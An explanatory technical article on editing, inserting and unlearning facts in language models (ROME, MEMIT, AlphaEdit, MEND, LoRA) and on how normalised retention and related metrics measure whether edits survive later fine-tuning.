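# Measuring how well inserted facts last in language models: retention, conflicting data and unlearning

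## How facts are written into a language model or removed from it

A large language model stores a good deal of factual knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of it comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Some of this knowledge is wrong from the start, and some becomes outdated. Retraining a model from scratch to correct a handful of facts is too expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper ways to change a finished model. Knowledge editing replaces or adds a fact, while unlearning removes knowledge, typically because it is private, under copyright or dangerous. Most studies of either method check whether the change worked, but fewer check whether it lasts when someone trains the model further.

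Each edit to a language model changes one association. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, where the object is the answer. In the paper's example, a GPT model continues "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", so its weights hold an association from (Space Needle, city) to Seattle. If an editor wants the answer to be Paris, the model before the change is the original model, and (Space Needle, city) → Paris is the inserted association. Associations run in one direction, so a prompt that starts from Seattle and asks for its famous landmark draws on a separate association, and changing both takes two edits.

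### Editing methods

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method that Meng and colleagues introduced with this example, is based on a claim about where models store facts. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. To find the parts that matter for recall, the researchers added noise to the subject's name until the right answer became unlikely, then restored one internal state at a time. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in the fifteenth layer, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points, and most of the effect at that position came through the feed-forward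 parts.

ROME therefore treats one feed-forward matrix $W$ as a lookup table. A vector $k_*$ that represents "Space Needle" goes in as the key, and the vector that comes out carries what the model has stored about the Space Needle. The method first searches for an output vector $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris", with a penalty that keeps its general description of the Space Needle as it was. It then changes the matrix:

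$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and including it keeps the change small in directions that other facts use heavily. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so $\hat{W}$ stores the new pair.

ROME writes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) builds on it with MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts together and spreads them over several layers (the third to the eighth in GPT-J). MEMIT does not require an exact match for each new fact, as ROME does. In each layer, it uses the matrix that fits the old and new keys with the smallest total squared error, so a new fact may be stored slightly inaccurately if an exact fit would disturb too much else.

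Small disturbances add up over a long series of edits. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by restricting the directions in which an edit may move the weights. Let $K_0$ be a matrix of keys for knowledge that should stay unchanged, in practice keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. The method multiplies every proposed change $\Delta$ by a projection $P$ such that $\Delta P K_0 = 0$. Then $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$, so the layer's output for those keys stays the same however large the edit. The set of directions with this property is called the null space. In real models almost no direction is completely unused, so the method treats directions with very little activity as free, which makes the guarantee approximate. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the original editing scores but found that performance degraded after about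 5,000 edits. The constraint protects old knowledge from the edits, but it doesn't stop later training from moving the weights in the same free directions.

MEND, introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), trains a separate set of small networks to edit the model. Ordinary training on one correction produces a gradient, which specifies how each weight should change to make the desired answer more likely, but applying it directly for a single example tends to overfit. MEND's networks turn this raw gradient into a more suitable weight update. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, so for a matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns the editing network needs only $2d$ inputs instead of $d^2$. The networks are trained to make the edited model answer a rephrased version of the question correctly while hardly changing its output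 on an unrelated question. Once they are trained, an edit such as changing the Space Needle's location to Paris takes a single step.

Some editing methods leave the model's weights unchanged, store new facts in an external memory and search it when a question arrives. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes one such method. Further training cannot overwrite a fact stored only in this memory, but it can change how the model uses the text it receives.

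### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrix $W$ and trains only an addition to it, $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and an inner width of 8, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and LoRA 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A variant called DoRA splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction to come closer to what full fine-tuning can do. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, describe such methods, which train few weights, as the standard way to adapt models in industry. Fine-tuning matters to durability because it can insert an association and is also the most likely change to the model afterwards.

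Fine-tuning long had a poor reputation as a way to insert facts, because a model trained on "The Space Needle is in Paris" may start to place other things in Paris too. Such side effects depend largely on the training objective, which usually pushes the new answer's probability towards 1 without controlling how the probabilities of other words change. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) stops pushing at a probability of 0.85 and penalises shifts among the alternatives. After 3,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both this method and an earlier fine-tuning editor, LocFT-BF, produced the new answers almost perfectly. On unrelated prompts, LocFT-BF kept only 1.87% of the original model's predictions, while KLOD kept 44.75%, which still means that more than half changed.

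Fine-tuning on synthetic documents inserts a fact through the training data instead. A developer has a language model write many texts that take the new fact for granted. If the fact is that the Space Needle is in Paris, the texts might include a travel guide that sends visitors there from the Louvre and a news item about repairs to the tower that quotes the mayor of Paris. The target model then trains on these texts by next-token prediction, much as it did in pretraining. Developers hope that a fact presented in many wordings, along with its consequences, will behave more like one learned in pretraining than a fact taught by repeating a single sentence would. This method needs far more text and computation per fact than ROME does.

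### Unlearning

Unlearning usually starts with a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and a retain set, which contains material the model should keep. One family of methods suppresses the answer by running training in reverse on the forget set, so that "Seattle" becomes less likely after the Space Needle prompt, while training normally on the retain set to limit changes to the rest of the model. Another family redirects the model by training it to reply "I don't know", to refuse, or to give a harmless substitute. Some methods do this redirection internally, by pushing the model's activations on the forbidden topic towards noise.

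Unlearning that redirects a model to a substitute answer is hard to tell apart from editing, and Cheng and colleagues note how closely the two fields are connected. They differ in what counts as success. An edit might aim to make the model say the Space Needle is in Paris, while unlearning its location aims to remove the knowledge that it is in Seattle. A model can stop saying "Seattle" while its weights still hold most of the information needed to say it, so researchers test unlearning by relearning, which means fine-tuning the model again to see whether the knowledge returns.

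### How researchers score an edit

Three scores recur in almost every editing study. Efficacy is the share of edits that succeed on the prompt the editor used. The paraphrase score applies the same test to rewordings, such as "In which city would you find the Space Needle?". The neighbourhood score measures whether facts about similar subjects stay unchanged, for example whether the model still places Pike Place Market in Seattle. The names vary. In *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) list reliability as another word for efficacy, generality for paraphrase, and specificity for locality, the property that the neighbourhood score tests. "Edit success" is used even more loosely. Mitchell and colleagues use it for an average over the edited prompt and its paraphrases. More generally, it is the share of edits for which the model gives, or prefers,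 the new answer, depending on the benchmark.

Results from Meng and colleagues for GPT-J, edited one fact at a time, show why a single score is not enough.

| Method | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Neighbourhood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
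| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The four methods have similar efficacy scores, but plain fine-tuning damaged nearly nine in ten of the neighbouring facts, and the limited version taught the model the wording of a sentence more than the fact it states. The usual summary is the harmonic mean of the three scores, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Plain fine-tuning gets 25.5, whereas an ordinary average would give 69.

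These figures come from CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built from deliberately false statements. In one record, the false statement is that the football linebacker Percy Snow is a goaltender, and the neighbourhood prompts are about other linebackers. The other standard benchmark, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions with true answers, and each question comes with a rewording and an unrelated question.

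The two also define success differently. An edit succeeds on CounterFact if the new answer is more likely than the old one, but on zsRE the new answer must be the model's first choice. Suppose an edit changes the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris, and the model then completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with these invented probabilities: London 0.40, Paris 0.25, Seattle 0.15. The edit passes CounterFact's test because Paris is more likely than Seattle, but fails zsRE's because the model would answer London. An edit that passes zsRE's test on a prompt like this also passes CounterFact's, since the most likely answer is more likely than the old one.

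Another weakness of comparing two answers is that a badly damaged model can still pass about half the time. In the MEMIT experiments, Meng and colleagues also applied ROME 10,000 times in a row to GPT-J. On CounterFact, the edited model scored close to chance, with 50.2% for efficacy, 50.4% for paraphrase and 50.2% for neighbourhood. On zsRE, its efficacy was 21.0%, below the unedited model's 26.4%. Fang and colleagues report a wider gap between the two benchmarks for ROME after 2,000 edits to Llama 3, with 64.4% on CounterFact and 2.0% on zsRE. The benchmarks contain different facts, so the scoring criterion does not explain all of that gap, but a CounterFact score in the fifties or sixties need not mean that half the edits work.

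Even so, CounterFact is not necessarily the easier benchmark overall, because its false answers start out improbable and its neighbourhood prompts are close to the edited fact. Suresh and Hariharan call it the more difficult of the two for the second reason. Studies also score CounterFact by different rules. Jeong and colleagues measure accuracy token by token, and an unedited Llama 3 model gets 0.87%. Fang and colleagues compare the two answers instead, and a closely related model gets 7.85% before editing. Token-by-token scoring is lenient in its own way, since the model is usually given the correct beginning of a long answer before it predicts the next token.

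### What the scores leave out

All these scores describe the model immediately after the change, but a deployed model is usually changed again. A company may edit a model and then fine-tune it for customer service, or download and adapt a model without knowing that somebody else has edited it. Cheng and colleagues tested this sequence and found that fine-tuning generally weakens edits, even when the fine-tuning data are unrelated to them. The survey by Mazzia and colleagues includes an early measure of durability, the success retain rate, which scores every edit again at the end of a series of edits but doesn't cover any other kind of later training.

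One question is how much of the inserted fact (Space Needle, city) → Paris remains after the model trains on something else, and how that depends on the amount and kind of training.

The other is resistance to contradiction. Later data may give a different answer for the same subject and relation, either because an attacker put it there or because most text about the Space Needle correctly places it in Seattle. The standard tests deliberately exclude this case. Before running MEMIT on CounterFact, Meng and colleagues removed every set of edits that gave one subject and relation two different answers. Yet editing itself shows that a conflicting answer can displace a stored one, and an efficacy of 99% doesn't indicate how much training it would take to displace the inserted answer, Paris.

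## Normalised retention: the formula and the choices that change its value

Suppose an editor writes 100 new facts into a model, including (Space Needle, city) → Paris. The original model passes the test on 20 of them, the edited model passes on 90, and after further training the model passes on 60. The insertion gained 70 successes and 40 of them remain, so retention is 40/70, or 57%. The final pass rate of 60% is not the retention figure because it doesn't account for the first two scores.

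Normalised retention, $R$, makes both corrections:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{later}} - S_{\text{original}}}{S_{\text{inserted}} - S_{\text{original}}}$$

$S$ can be any score that rises as the model favours the new answer more. $S_{\text{original}}$ is the original model's score, $S_{\text{inserted}}$ the score just after the insertion, and $S_{\text{later}}$ the score after further training. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) rescale scores this way in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, where they teach a model 20 invented facts one after another. Cheng and colleagues publish the success rates needed to calculate $R$ but do not calculate it themselves. Unlearning research has a similar measure, the recovery fraction, which is the share of removed performance that relearning brings back.

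### What the values mean

An $R$ of 1 means the score is as high as it was just after the insertion, and an $R$ of 0 means it has fallen back to the original model's level. A model that loses the new answer does not necessarily return to the old one. In one case from Cheng and colleagues, the original model's answer for where Laurent Cars worked was Paris, an edit changed it to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning it was London.

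$R$ can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as it did in two of their experiments with GPT2-XL. Each began with 1,000 zsRE edits and continued with full fine-tuning on commonsense questions. The original model scored 32.8%. MEMIT raised this to 77.9%, and fine-tuning raised it further to 81.2%, so $R$ is 1.07. Some edits that had failed began to work after fine-tuning, and in the examples the researchers inspected, the new answer tended to be a common word, such as "English" or "French". AlphaEdit raised the score to 93.1%, but fine-tuning then cut it to 24.7%, below the original score, so $R$ is −0.13. A negative value usually means that the later training did damage beyond removing the insertion.

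### When the insertion barely worked

The denominator of $R$ is the gain from the insertion, so a small gain makes the result unstable. When Cheng and colleagues used MEMIT to write 10,000 zsRE facts into Llama2, success rose only from 45.6% to 48.6%. After LoRA fine-tuning it was still 48.6%, so $R$ is about 1, which indicates full retention, but of a gain of only 3 points. After full fine-tuning success was 14.0%, and $R$ is −10.5. If the original score had been one point higher, $R$ would be about −16. These values don't usefully describe durability, so $R$ should always appear next to the score just after insertion.

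O'Neill and colleagues deal with this by leaving out weak insertions. They keep a result only if the initial training on a fact raised the log-probability of a sentence stating it by more than 0.05. This threshold is low. With natural logarithms, it means that the sentence became about 5% more likely, and for a fact that barely passes, a later fall of 0.05 would take $R$ from 1 to 0. They also report medians, which a few extreme values hardly affect. Because a cut-off like this limits the result to facts that passed it, a study that uses one should also report how many facts it dropped.

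### Log-probability, probability or success

Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same number, leaves $R$ unchanged. A study can therefore use natural or base-10 logarithms, or write success as 0.6 or 60%, without affecting $R$. Switching from log-probabilities to probabilities can change $R$, because the logarithm stretches differences between small probabilities more than differences between large ones.

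In an invented example, an editor inserts Paris as the location of the Space Needle, and the model then trains on other data. After this training, "Paris" has a probability of 0.03, "Seattle" 0.02 and "London" 0.60.

| Score for "Paris" | Original model | Just after insertion | After further training | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −9 | −1 | −3.5 | 0.69 |
| Probability | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
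| More likely than "Seattle" (1 = yes) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The model's first choice (1 = yes) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four values describe the same model and the same fact. The first is $(-3.5 + 9)/(-1 + 9) = 5.5/8$, and the second is $(0.0302 - 0.0001)/(0.3679 - 0.0001)$.

Log-probability is the right scale for checking whether the insertion has left a trace in the weights. The insertion made "Paris" about 3,000 times as likely as before, and after further training the answer is still about 245 times as likely as in the original model. Probability is the better scale for measuring how often the model will output "Paris". If the model samples its answers according to their probabilities, further training has cut this from 37 times in 100 to 3. The third row of the table uses CounterFact's success test, and the fourth uses zsRE's stricter one.

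The log scale also makes implausible facts look more durable. If the original log-probability in the example had been −14 instead of −9, with the other two values unchanged, $R$ would rise from 0.69 to 0.81. The model would output "Paris" just as often, and $R$ on the probability scale would stay at 0.08. Comparisons between true and false insertions on the log scale therefore have to account for their different starting log-probabilities.

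The gap between the scales also appears in real data. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which a model learned a fact from repeated statements, then learned other facts and answered every test question about the first one wrongly. Measured by correct answers, retention was zero in these cases, but the median $R$ on the log scale was 0.69, which happens to match the invented example.

### Simpler measures that ignore the starting point

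Many studies divide the later score by the score just after insertion, or report how much of that score has gone. Cheng and colleagues use the second version:

$$\text{proportional drop} = \frac{S_{\text{inserted}} - S_{\text{later}}}{S_{\text{inserted}}}$$

This is 1 minus the plain ratio $S_{\text{later}}/S_{\text{inserted}}$, and it ignores the original model.

One of their experiments shows how much difference that makes. They made 100 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned all the layers, only the edited layers or only the unedited layers, to find out where edits are vulnerable. The success rate was 20% in the original model and 96% after editing.

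| Layers fine-tuned | Success afterwards (%) | Plain ratio | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Only the edited layers | 66 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Only the other layers | 72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

For the edited layers, $R$ is $(66 - 20)/(96 - 20) = 0.61$. The plain ratio is higher because it counts the 20% that the original model already passed as part of the edit's effect. With only 100 edits, each edit changes $R$ by about 0.013, so the value of 1.03 comes from just two extra successes.

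This experiment may also be mislabelled. The paper gives the model as Llama2, but its full results list the same numbers for GPT2-XL. In those results, the success rate is 100% just after editing and 96% after LoRA fine-tuning. If they are right, $R$ is 0.98, 0.58 and 0.65, and there is no longer an apparent improvement after training all the layers. The order of the three conditions stays the same.

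The general relation between the two measures is

$$R = \frac{q - b}{1 - b}, \qquad q = \frac{S_{\text{later}}}{S_{\text{inserted}}}, \quad b = \frac{S_{\text{original}}}{S_{\text{inserted}}}$$

When the original model scores zero, $b$ is zero and $R$ equals the plain ratio. The higher the original score, the more the plain ratio overstates what is left of a weakened insertion. This matters most on zsRE, where the answers are true and a model may give many of them before any edit. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama2, LoRA fine-tuning reduced zsRE success from 93.2% to 50.5%. The original model scored 45.6%, so $R$ is only 0.10, although the proportional drop of 46% suggests that more than half of the effect survived.

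A different normalisation divides by the room for improvement in place of the improvement achieved. von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues (2026), in *IWIBench*, use it in a benchmark that tests whether one language model can change another by rewriting its weights directly. With $b$ now standing for the original success rate and $e$ for the rate after editing, the gain is

$$g = \max\left(0, \frac{e - b}{1 - b}\right)$$

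This suits a test of how well an edit worked, because a gain of 1 means the model answers every target question correctly. As a measure of durability, it would not distinguish a weak insertion from a later loss. If an edit raises success from 20% to 60% and later training lowers it to 50%, $R$ is 0.75 because three quarters of the gain remains. The IWIBench formula gives 0.375, mostly because the edit was weak from the start.

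The benchmark also replaces negative gains with zero, which can hide damage. The editing model GLM 5.3 improved one of 30 tasks and worsened another. Its overall score is slightly positive, although the target model's correct answers fell from 104 to 85 out of 551. For this reason, von Csefalvay and colleagues also publish the signed changes. Rounding negative values of $R$ up to zero before averaging likewise makes retention look better than it is.

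### Counting the edits that fail

$R$ and the proportional drop usually compare overall success rates, so they don't show which edits failed. Cheng and colleagues introduced the edit flip ratio for this purpose, describing it as the share of initially successful edits that fail after fine-tuning. However, their formula divides by the total number of edits instead of the number that first succeeded. If 60 of 100 edits work at first and 15 of those then fail, the ratio is 25% by the description but 15% by the formula.

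An average can hide such failures when other edits start to work. In an invented set of 100 edits, the original model passes 10 tests and the edited model passes 90. Fine-tuning breaks 9 of the 90 working edits, but 6 of the 10 failed edits start to work, so the model passes 87. The success rate has dropped by 3 points, the proportional drop is 3.3%, and $R$ is $(87 - 10)/(90 - 10) = 0.96$. The edit flip ratio is 10%. The flip ratio is the relevant number for a company that checked one important correction before fine-tuning and found that it worked.

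IWIBench applies the same principle to side effects. Its control questions test behaviour that an edit should not change, and its retention score covers only those the unedited model answered correctly. If an edit breaks ten correct answers and fixes ten wrong ones, the score still goes down.

If a study applies one pass-or-fail rule throughout, the drop in the success rate cannot be larger than the flip ratio. Let $a$ of $N$ edits succeed at first, let $f$ of these later fail, and let $m$ edits that had failed begin to work. Then

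$$\text{drop} = \frac{f - m}{N} \le \frac{f}{N} \le \frac{f}{a} = \text{edit flip ratio}$$

Several zsRE results from Cheng and colleagues break this rule. After 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, LoRA fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 10.3 points, but the reported flip ratio is 5%. For 100 AlphaEdit edits, the success rate fell by 14.6 points, but the reported flip ratio is zero.

The definitions in the paper's appendix may explain this. The zsRE success rate uses the first-choice test, but the flip ratio only compares the new answer with the old one. In the Space Needle example, "London" overtakes "Paris" but "Seattle" does not. An edit like that lowers the zsRE success rate but doesn't count as flipped.

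The zsRE score also seems to give credit for partly correct answers. GPT-J's success rate after 100 MEMIT edits was 99.07%, which can't be the average of 100 pass-or-fail results. In one of the paper's examples, the target was "12 May 1977" and the edited model produced "1 May 1977". Token-by-token scoring would count most of that answer as correct. If the score works this way, fine-tuning can lower the average by making parts of answers wrong, even if no edit changes from pass to fail.

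Different definitions probably don't explain every discrepancy. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J, fine-tuning with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, cut zsRE success from 89.8% to 23.6%. An unedited model with the same fine-tuning scored 22.5%, so almost none of the edits seem to have survived, yet the reported flip ratio is 0%. It is more likely that one of these figures is wrong than that all 10,000 new answers stopped being the model's top choice but remained more probable than the old ones.

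The CounterFact results are also inconsistent, even though the paper uses the same rule there for success and for flips. With 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, success was 100% both before and after LoRA fine-tuning, so the flip ratio should be 0%, but the paper reports 3%. With 10,000 edits, success fell from 99.1% to 94.3%, so at most 5.7% of the edits can have failed after fine-tuning, but the reported flip ratio is 22.4%. The two measures must come from different tests or different sets of facts, so one can't be reliably calculated from the other.

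Papers could prevent this by reporting how many edits fall into each of the four groups that Cheng and colleagues use: stable (successful before and after fine-tuning), erased (successful only before), emergent (successful only after) and impossible (never successful). If all edits were scored by the same rule, readers could use these counts to calculate the success rates, the proportional drop and the flip ratio. If they also knew how many of the same tests the original model passed, they could calculate $R$.

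### Which floor to subtract

The standard formula subtracts the original model's score, but further training can change that score even in a model that nobody has edited. A second option is to give an unedited copy the same fine-tuning and use it for comparison:

$$R_{\text{matched}} = \frac{S_{\text{edited, then tuned}} - S_{\text{unedited, then tuned}}}{S_{\text{inserted}} - S_{\text{original}}}$$

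The numerator now compares two models with the same fine-tuning, only one of which received the edit.

Llama2's CounterFact results show why this can matter. Success was 11.4% in the original model, 100% after 100 MEMIT edits and 47% after full fine-tuning, so $R$ is 0.40. But when Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned an unedited Llama2 in the same way, it scored 45%, only 2 points below the edited model, so $R_{\text{matched}}$ is 0.02. Both scores are close to the 50% that a badly damaged model gets on CounterFact by chance, and the neighbourhood score also fell to about that level. Most of the apparent retention therefore seems to come from damage to the model.

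The floor must also come from the same facts as the other scores. The exact original score, 11.37%, cannot be a share of 100 facts, so it probably comes from a larger set. This mismatch hardly matters here because the gap between the two results is so large, but it could change the result of a closer comparison.

For the 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT2-XL, the matched floor changes the result from $R = -0.13$ to $R_{\text{matched}} = 0.11$. Full fine-tuning lowered an unedited GPT2-XL from 32.8% to 18.0% on zsRE, while the edited model ended at 24.7%, so a small part of the insertion's effect seems to have survived a general decline. For the MEMIT edits, the matched floor raises the result from 1.07 to 1.40. Fine-tuning lowered the unedited model's score but not the edited one's, and the matched formula counts the whole difference as retention. A value that far above 1 is a sign that the effects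 of editing and fine-tuning aren't additive.

The standard formula and the matched comparison often give the same value. Without any edits, GPT-J scored 23.5% on zsRE before LoRA fine-tuning and 23.4% after it, and for 10,000 MEMIT edits both formulas give 0.59. They are likely to give different values when the later training is heavy, or when its data contain the inserted fact. In the second case, the new training may teach the fact again, and the standard formula would count the result as retention of the original insertion. The standard formula is enough to show whether the model is still better on these facts than before anyone changed it. To find out whether the insertion itself still has an effect, a study needs the matched comparison, which requires an extra training run.

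### Averaging over facts

A study can calculate $R$ for each fact and average the results, or add up the gains for all facts and calculate $R$ once. These invented log-probabilities show how much the two values can differ.

| Fact | Original model | Just after insertion | After further training | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −9 | −1 | −5 | 0.50 |
| B | −2 | −1.8 | −2.4 | −2.00 |
| C | −10 | −1 | −3 | 0.78 |

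The mean of the three values of $R$ is −0.24, and the median is 0.50. The total gain across the three facts is 17.2, of which 10.6 remains, so the pooled $R$ is 0.62. Fact B makes the mean negative. The model already gave it a fairly high probability, so the insertion added only 0.2. That gain is still four times the cut-off that O'Neill and colleagues use, so a cut-off alone doesn't make the mean reliable. Pooling gives the most weight to the facts that gained the most, while the median treats every fact equally and limits the influence of extreme values.

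With pass-or-fail scores, $R$ is undefined for any fact where the original model already passed or the insertion failed, because the gain is zero. Among the facts that changed from fail to pass, $R$ is 1 if the edit is still there and 0 if it isn't, so the average of $R$ over those facts is 1 minus the edit flip ratio.

What counts as one observation also matters. O'Neill and colleagues repeated their experiment with three random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, and took medians over fact-seed pairs. The 54 cases of complete failure therefore come from at most 20 different facts. Some facts may be easier to forget than others whatever the seed, so 54 pairs provide less information than 54 separate facts would. The researchers accounted for this in their confidence intervals on accuracy by resampling whole facts.

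Averages across experiments can be just as misleading. For GPT2-XL with full fine-tuning on zsRE, Cheng and colleagues report an average proportional drop of 35.4%, but none of the six experiments in the group had a drop near that figure. Success rose by 1% to 4% in the three MEMIT experiments and fell by 65% to 81% in the three AlphaEdit experiments.

IWIBench is another example. Its 551 target questions fall into ten families of tasks, with 384 questions in the two largest and only four in the smallest. The benchmark therefore averages within each family and then weights the families equally. GPT-6 Astra has a higher overall score than GPT-6.1 Sol at its low reasoning setting, 0.436 against 0.425, although it produced fewer correct target answers, 251 against 279. The weighting may not be the only reason, because the score also adjusts for room for improvement and for side effects. The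 same choice arises in durability studies when the facts fall into unequal groups, such as many birthplaces and only a few job titles. Pooling all the facts estimates retention for a typical fact in that collection, while equal weighting estimates it for a typical kind of fact.

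## How much of an edit survives fine-tuning on other tasks

Cheng and colleagues edited language models, fine-tuned them on unrelated tasks and then scored the edits again. Their 254 configurations vary the model, benchmark, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. The main models were GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion), Llama2 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The researchers wrote 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts into a model with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then applied LoRA, DoRA or full fine-tuning. They also tried a DeepSeek model but left it out of the fine-tuning tests because editing it hardly worked. In one setting, only 0.4% of 10,000 edits succeeded.

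Most of the fine-tuning used commonsense questions from eight datasets, seven of them multiple-choice and one yes-or-no. These questions have little to do with the edited facts, so they are close to a neutral control. A few runs instead used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

### More edits, larger losses

The table gives the zsRE success rates before and after LoRA fine-tuning on the commonsense data. The normalised retention values, $R$, use the original models' scores of 23.5% for GPT-J, 32.8% for GPT2-XL and 45.6% for Llama2.

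| Model | Edits | MEMIT (%) | R | AlphaEdit (%) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 100 | 99.1 → 88.8 | 0.86 | 99.3 → 84.7 | 0.81 |
| GPT-J | 1,000 | 99.1 → 84.5 | 0.81 | 99.3 → 84.7 | 0.81 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 96.6 → 66.5 | 0.59 | 89.8 → 50.0 | 0.40 |
| GPT2-XL | 100 | 80.0 → 58.4 | 0.54 | 97.2 → 67.8 | 0.54 |
| GPT2-XL | 1,000 | 77.9 → 43.5 | 0.24 | 93.1 → 54.5 | 0.36 |
| GPT2-XL | 10,000 | 62.6 → 20.3 | −0.42 | 62.3 → 25.8 | −0.24 |
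| Llama2 | 100 | 86.0 → 76.3 | 0.76 | 93.3 → 58.0 | 0.26 |
| Llama2 | 1,000 | 51.4 → 46.5 | 0.16 | 93.2 → 50.5 | 0.10 |
| Llama2 | 10,000 | 48.6 → 48.6 | 1.00 | 84.3 → 46.0 | 0.01 |

The success rate falls by the most points for 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama2. With 10,000 edits, the final success rate is almost the same as the original model's. MEMIT's last two results for Llama2 can't be used to judge how well edits last, because those edits had barely worked before fine-tuning.

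Retention generally falls as the number of edits rises. MEMIT and AlphaEdit fit all their facts into the same few matrices, so with more edits each fact probably has a smaller margin over competing answers. A durability result for 100 edits is therefore weak evidence of how well 10,000 edits would last.

The abstract's headline figure, 25.27%, is lower than many of these losses. It is the share of successful edits that failed after fine-tuning in the worst case for GPT-J, which was 10,000 AlphaEdit edits followed by LoRA. The success rate in that experiment fell by 39.8 points. The paper reports this share, called the edit flip ratio, only for GPT-J, which retained its edits better than the other models.

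### LoRA, DoRA and full fine-tuning

Cheng and colleagues conclude that DoRA removes slightly more edits than LoRA, with average proportional drops of 29.88% and 28.71%. But their table of drops appears to have the two columns exchanged. For 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, for instance, success fell from 99.07% to 88.79% after LoRA, a drop of 10.4%, which the table lists under DoRA. Recalculating all the drops from the success rates gives these averages for zsRE:

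| Model | LoRA (%) | DoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 21.7 | 24.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT2-XL | 44.8 | 42.3 | 35.4 |
| Llama2 | 25.0 | 19.7 | 74.4 |
| All three | 30.5 | 28.7 | 38.1 |

LoRA now removes slightly more of the edits than DoRA, but this depends on two suspicious results. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, DoRA left the success rate unchanged to two decimal places in both GPT-J and Llama2, while LoRA cut it by 15% and 38%. Without those two experiments, the average reductions are 31.0% for LoRA and 32.3% for DoRA, so the order reverses again. The researchers repeated some fine-tuning runs with other random seeds, but only to check how much commonsense accuracy varied, which was by 3.7 to 5.4 points. How much edit survival varies between runs is unknown, so the data don't support a ranking of LoRA and DoRA.

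The results behind the average for full fine-tuning vary even more. In GPT-J, full fine-tuning removed about 1% or less of the success rate after 100 or 1,000 edits, and it removed less than LoRA at every size. In all six Llama2 experiments, it removed between 71% and 80% and left the model below its original score. This suggests that fine-tuning damaged the model more generally, on top of any loss of edits.

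Cheng and colleagues also suggest that larger models retain edits better, but Llama2, the largest of the three models in the table, lost about as much overall as GPT2-XL, the smallest. They suggest that GPT-J may be stable because of the width of its feed-forward layers. The three models also differ in training data and design, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of width.

### Other methods and data

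DoRA fine-tuning lowered MEND's success rate on zsRE by 17 to 19 points in all four models, whether they had received 1,000 or 10,000 edits. In Llama 3.1, it fell from 82.2% to 63.4% with 1,000 edits and from 62.2% to 44.6% with 10,000. As the paper says, fine-tuning removed a larger proportion of the edits at the larger scale, but only because the success rate started lower. On CounterFact, MEND's success rate was below 1% before fine-tuning, so that benchmark can't be used to measure how well its edits last.

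LoRA fine-tuning hardly changed the success rate of CounterFact edits to GPT-J. The rate fell by 0, 1 and 4.8 points for the three MEMIT batch sizes and rose slightly for 1,000 and 10,000 AlphaEdit edits. The researchers attribute the smaller losses on CounterFact to its easier test. In Llama2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, however, LoRA reduced CounterFact success from 99.1% to 52.4%, about as steep a drop as on zsRE. The original Llama2 passed far fewer tests on CounterFact than on zsRE, so $R$ is 0.47 on CounterFact and 0.10 on zsRE. The 0.47 may still overstate retention, since a damaged model can pass about half of CounterFact's tests by chance. The paper's results for 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama2 can't be used for this comparison because the same four numbers appear for both benchmarks, which must be a copying error.

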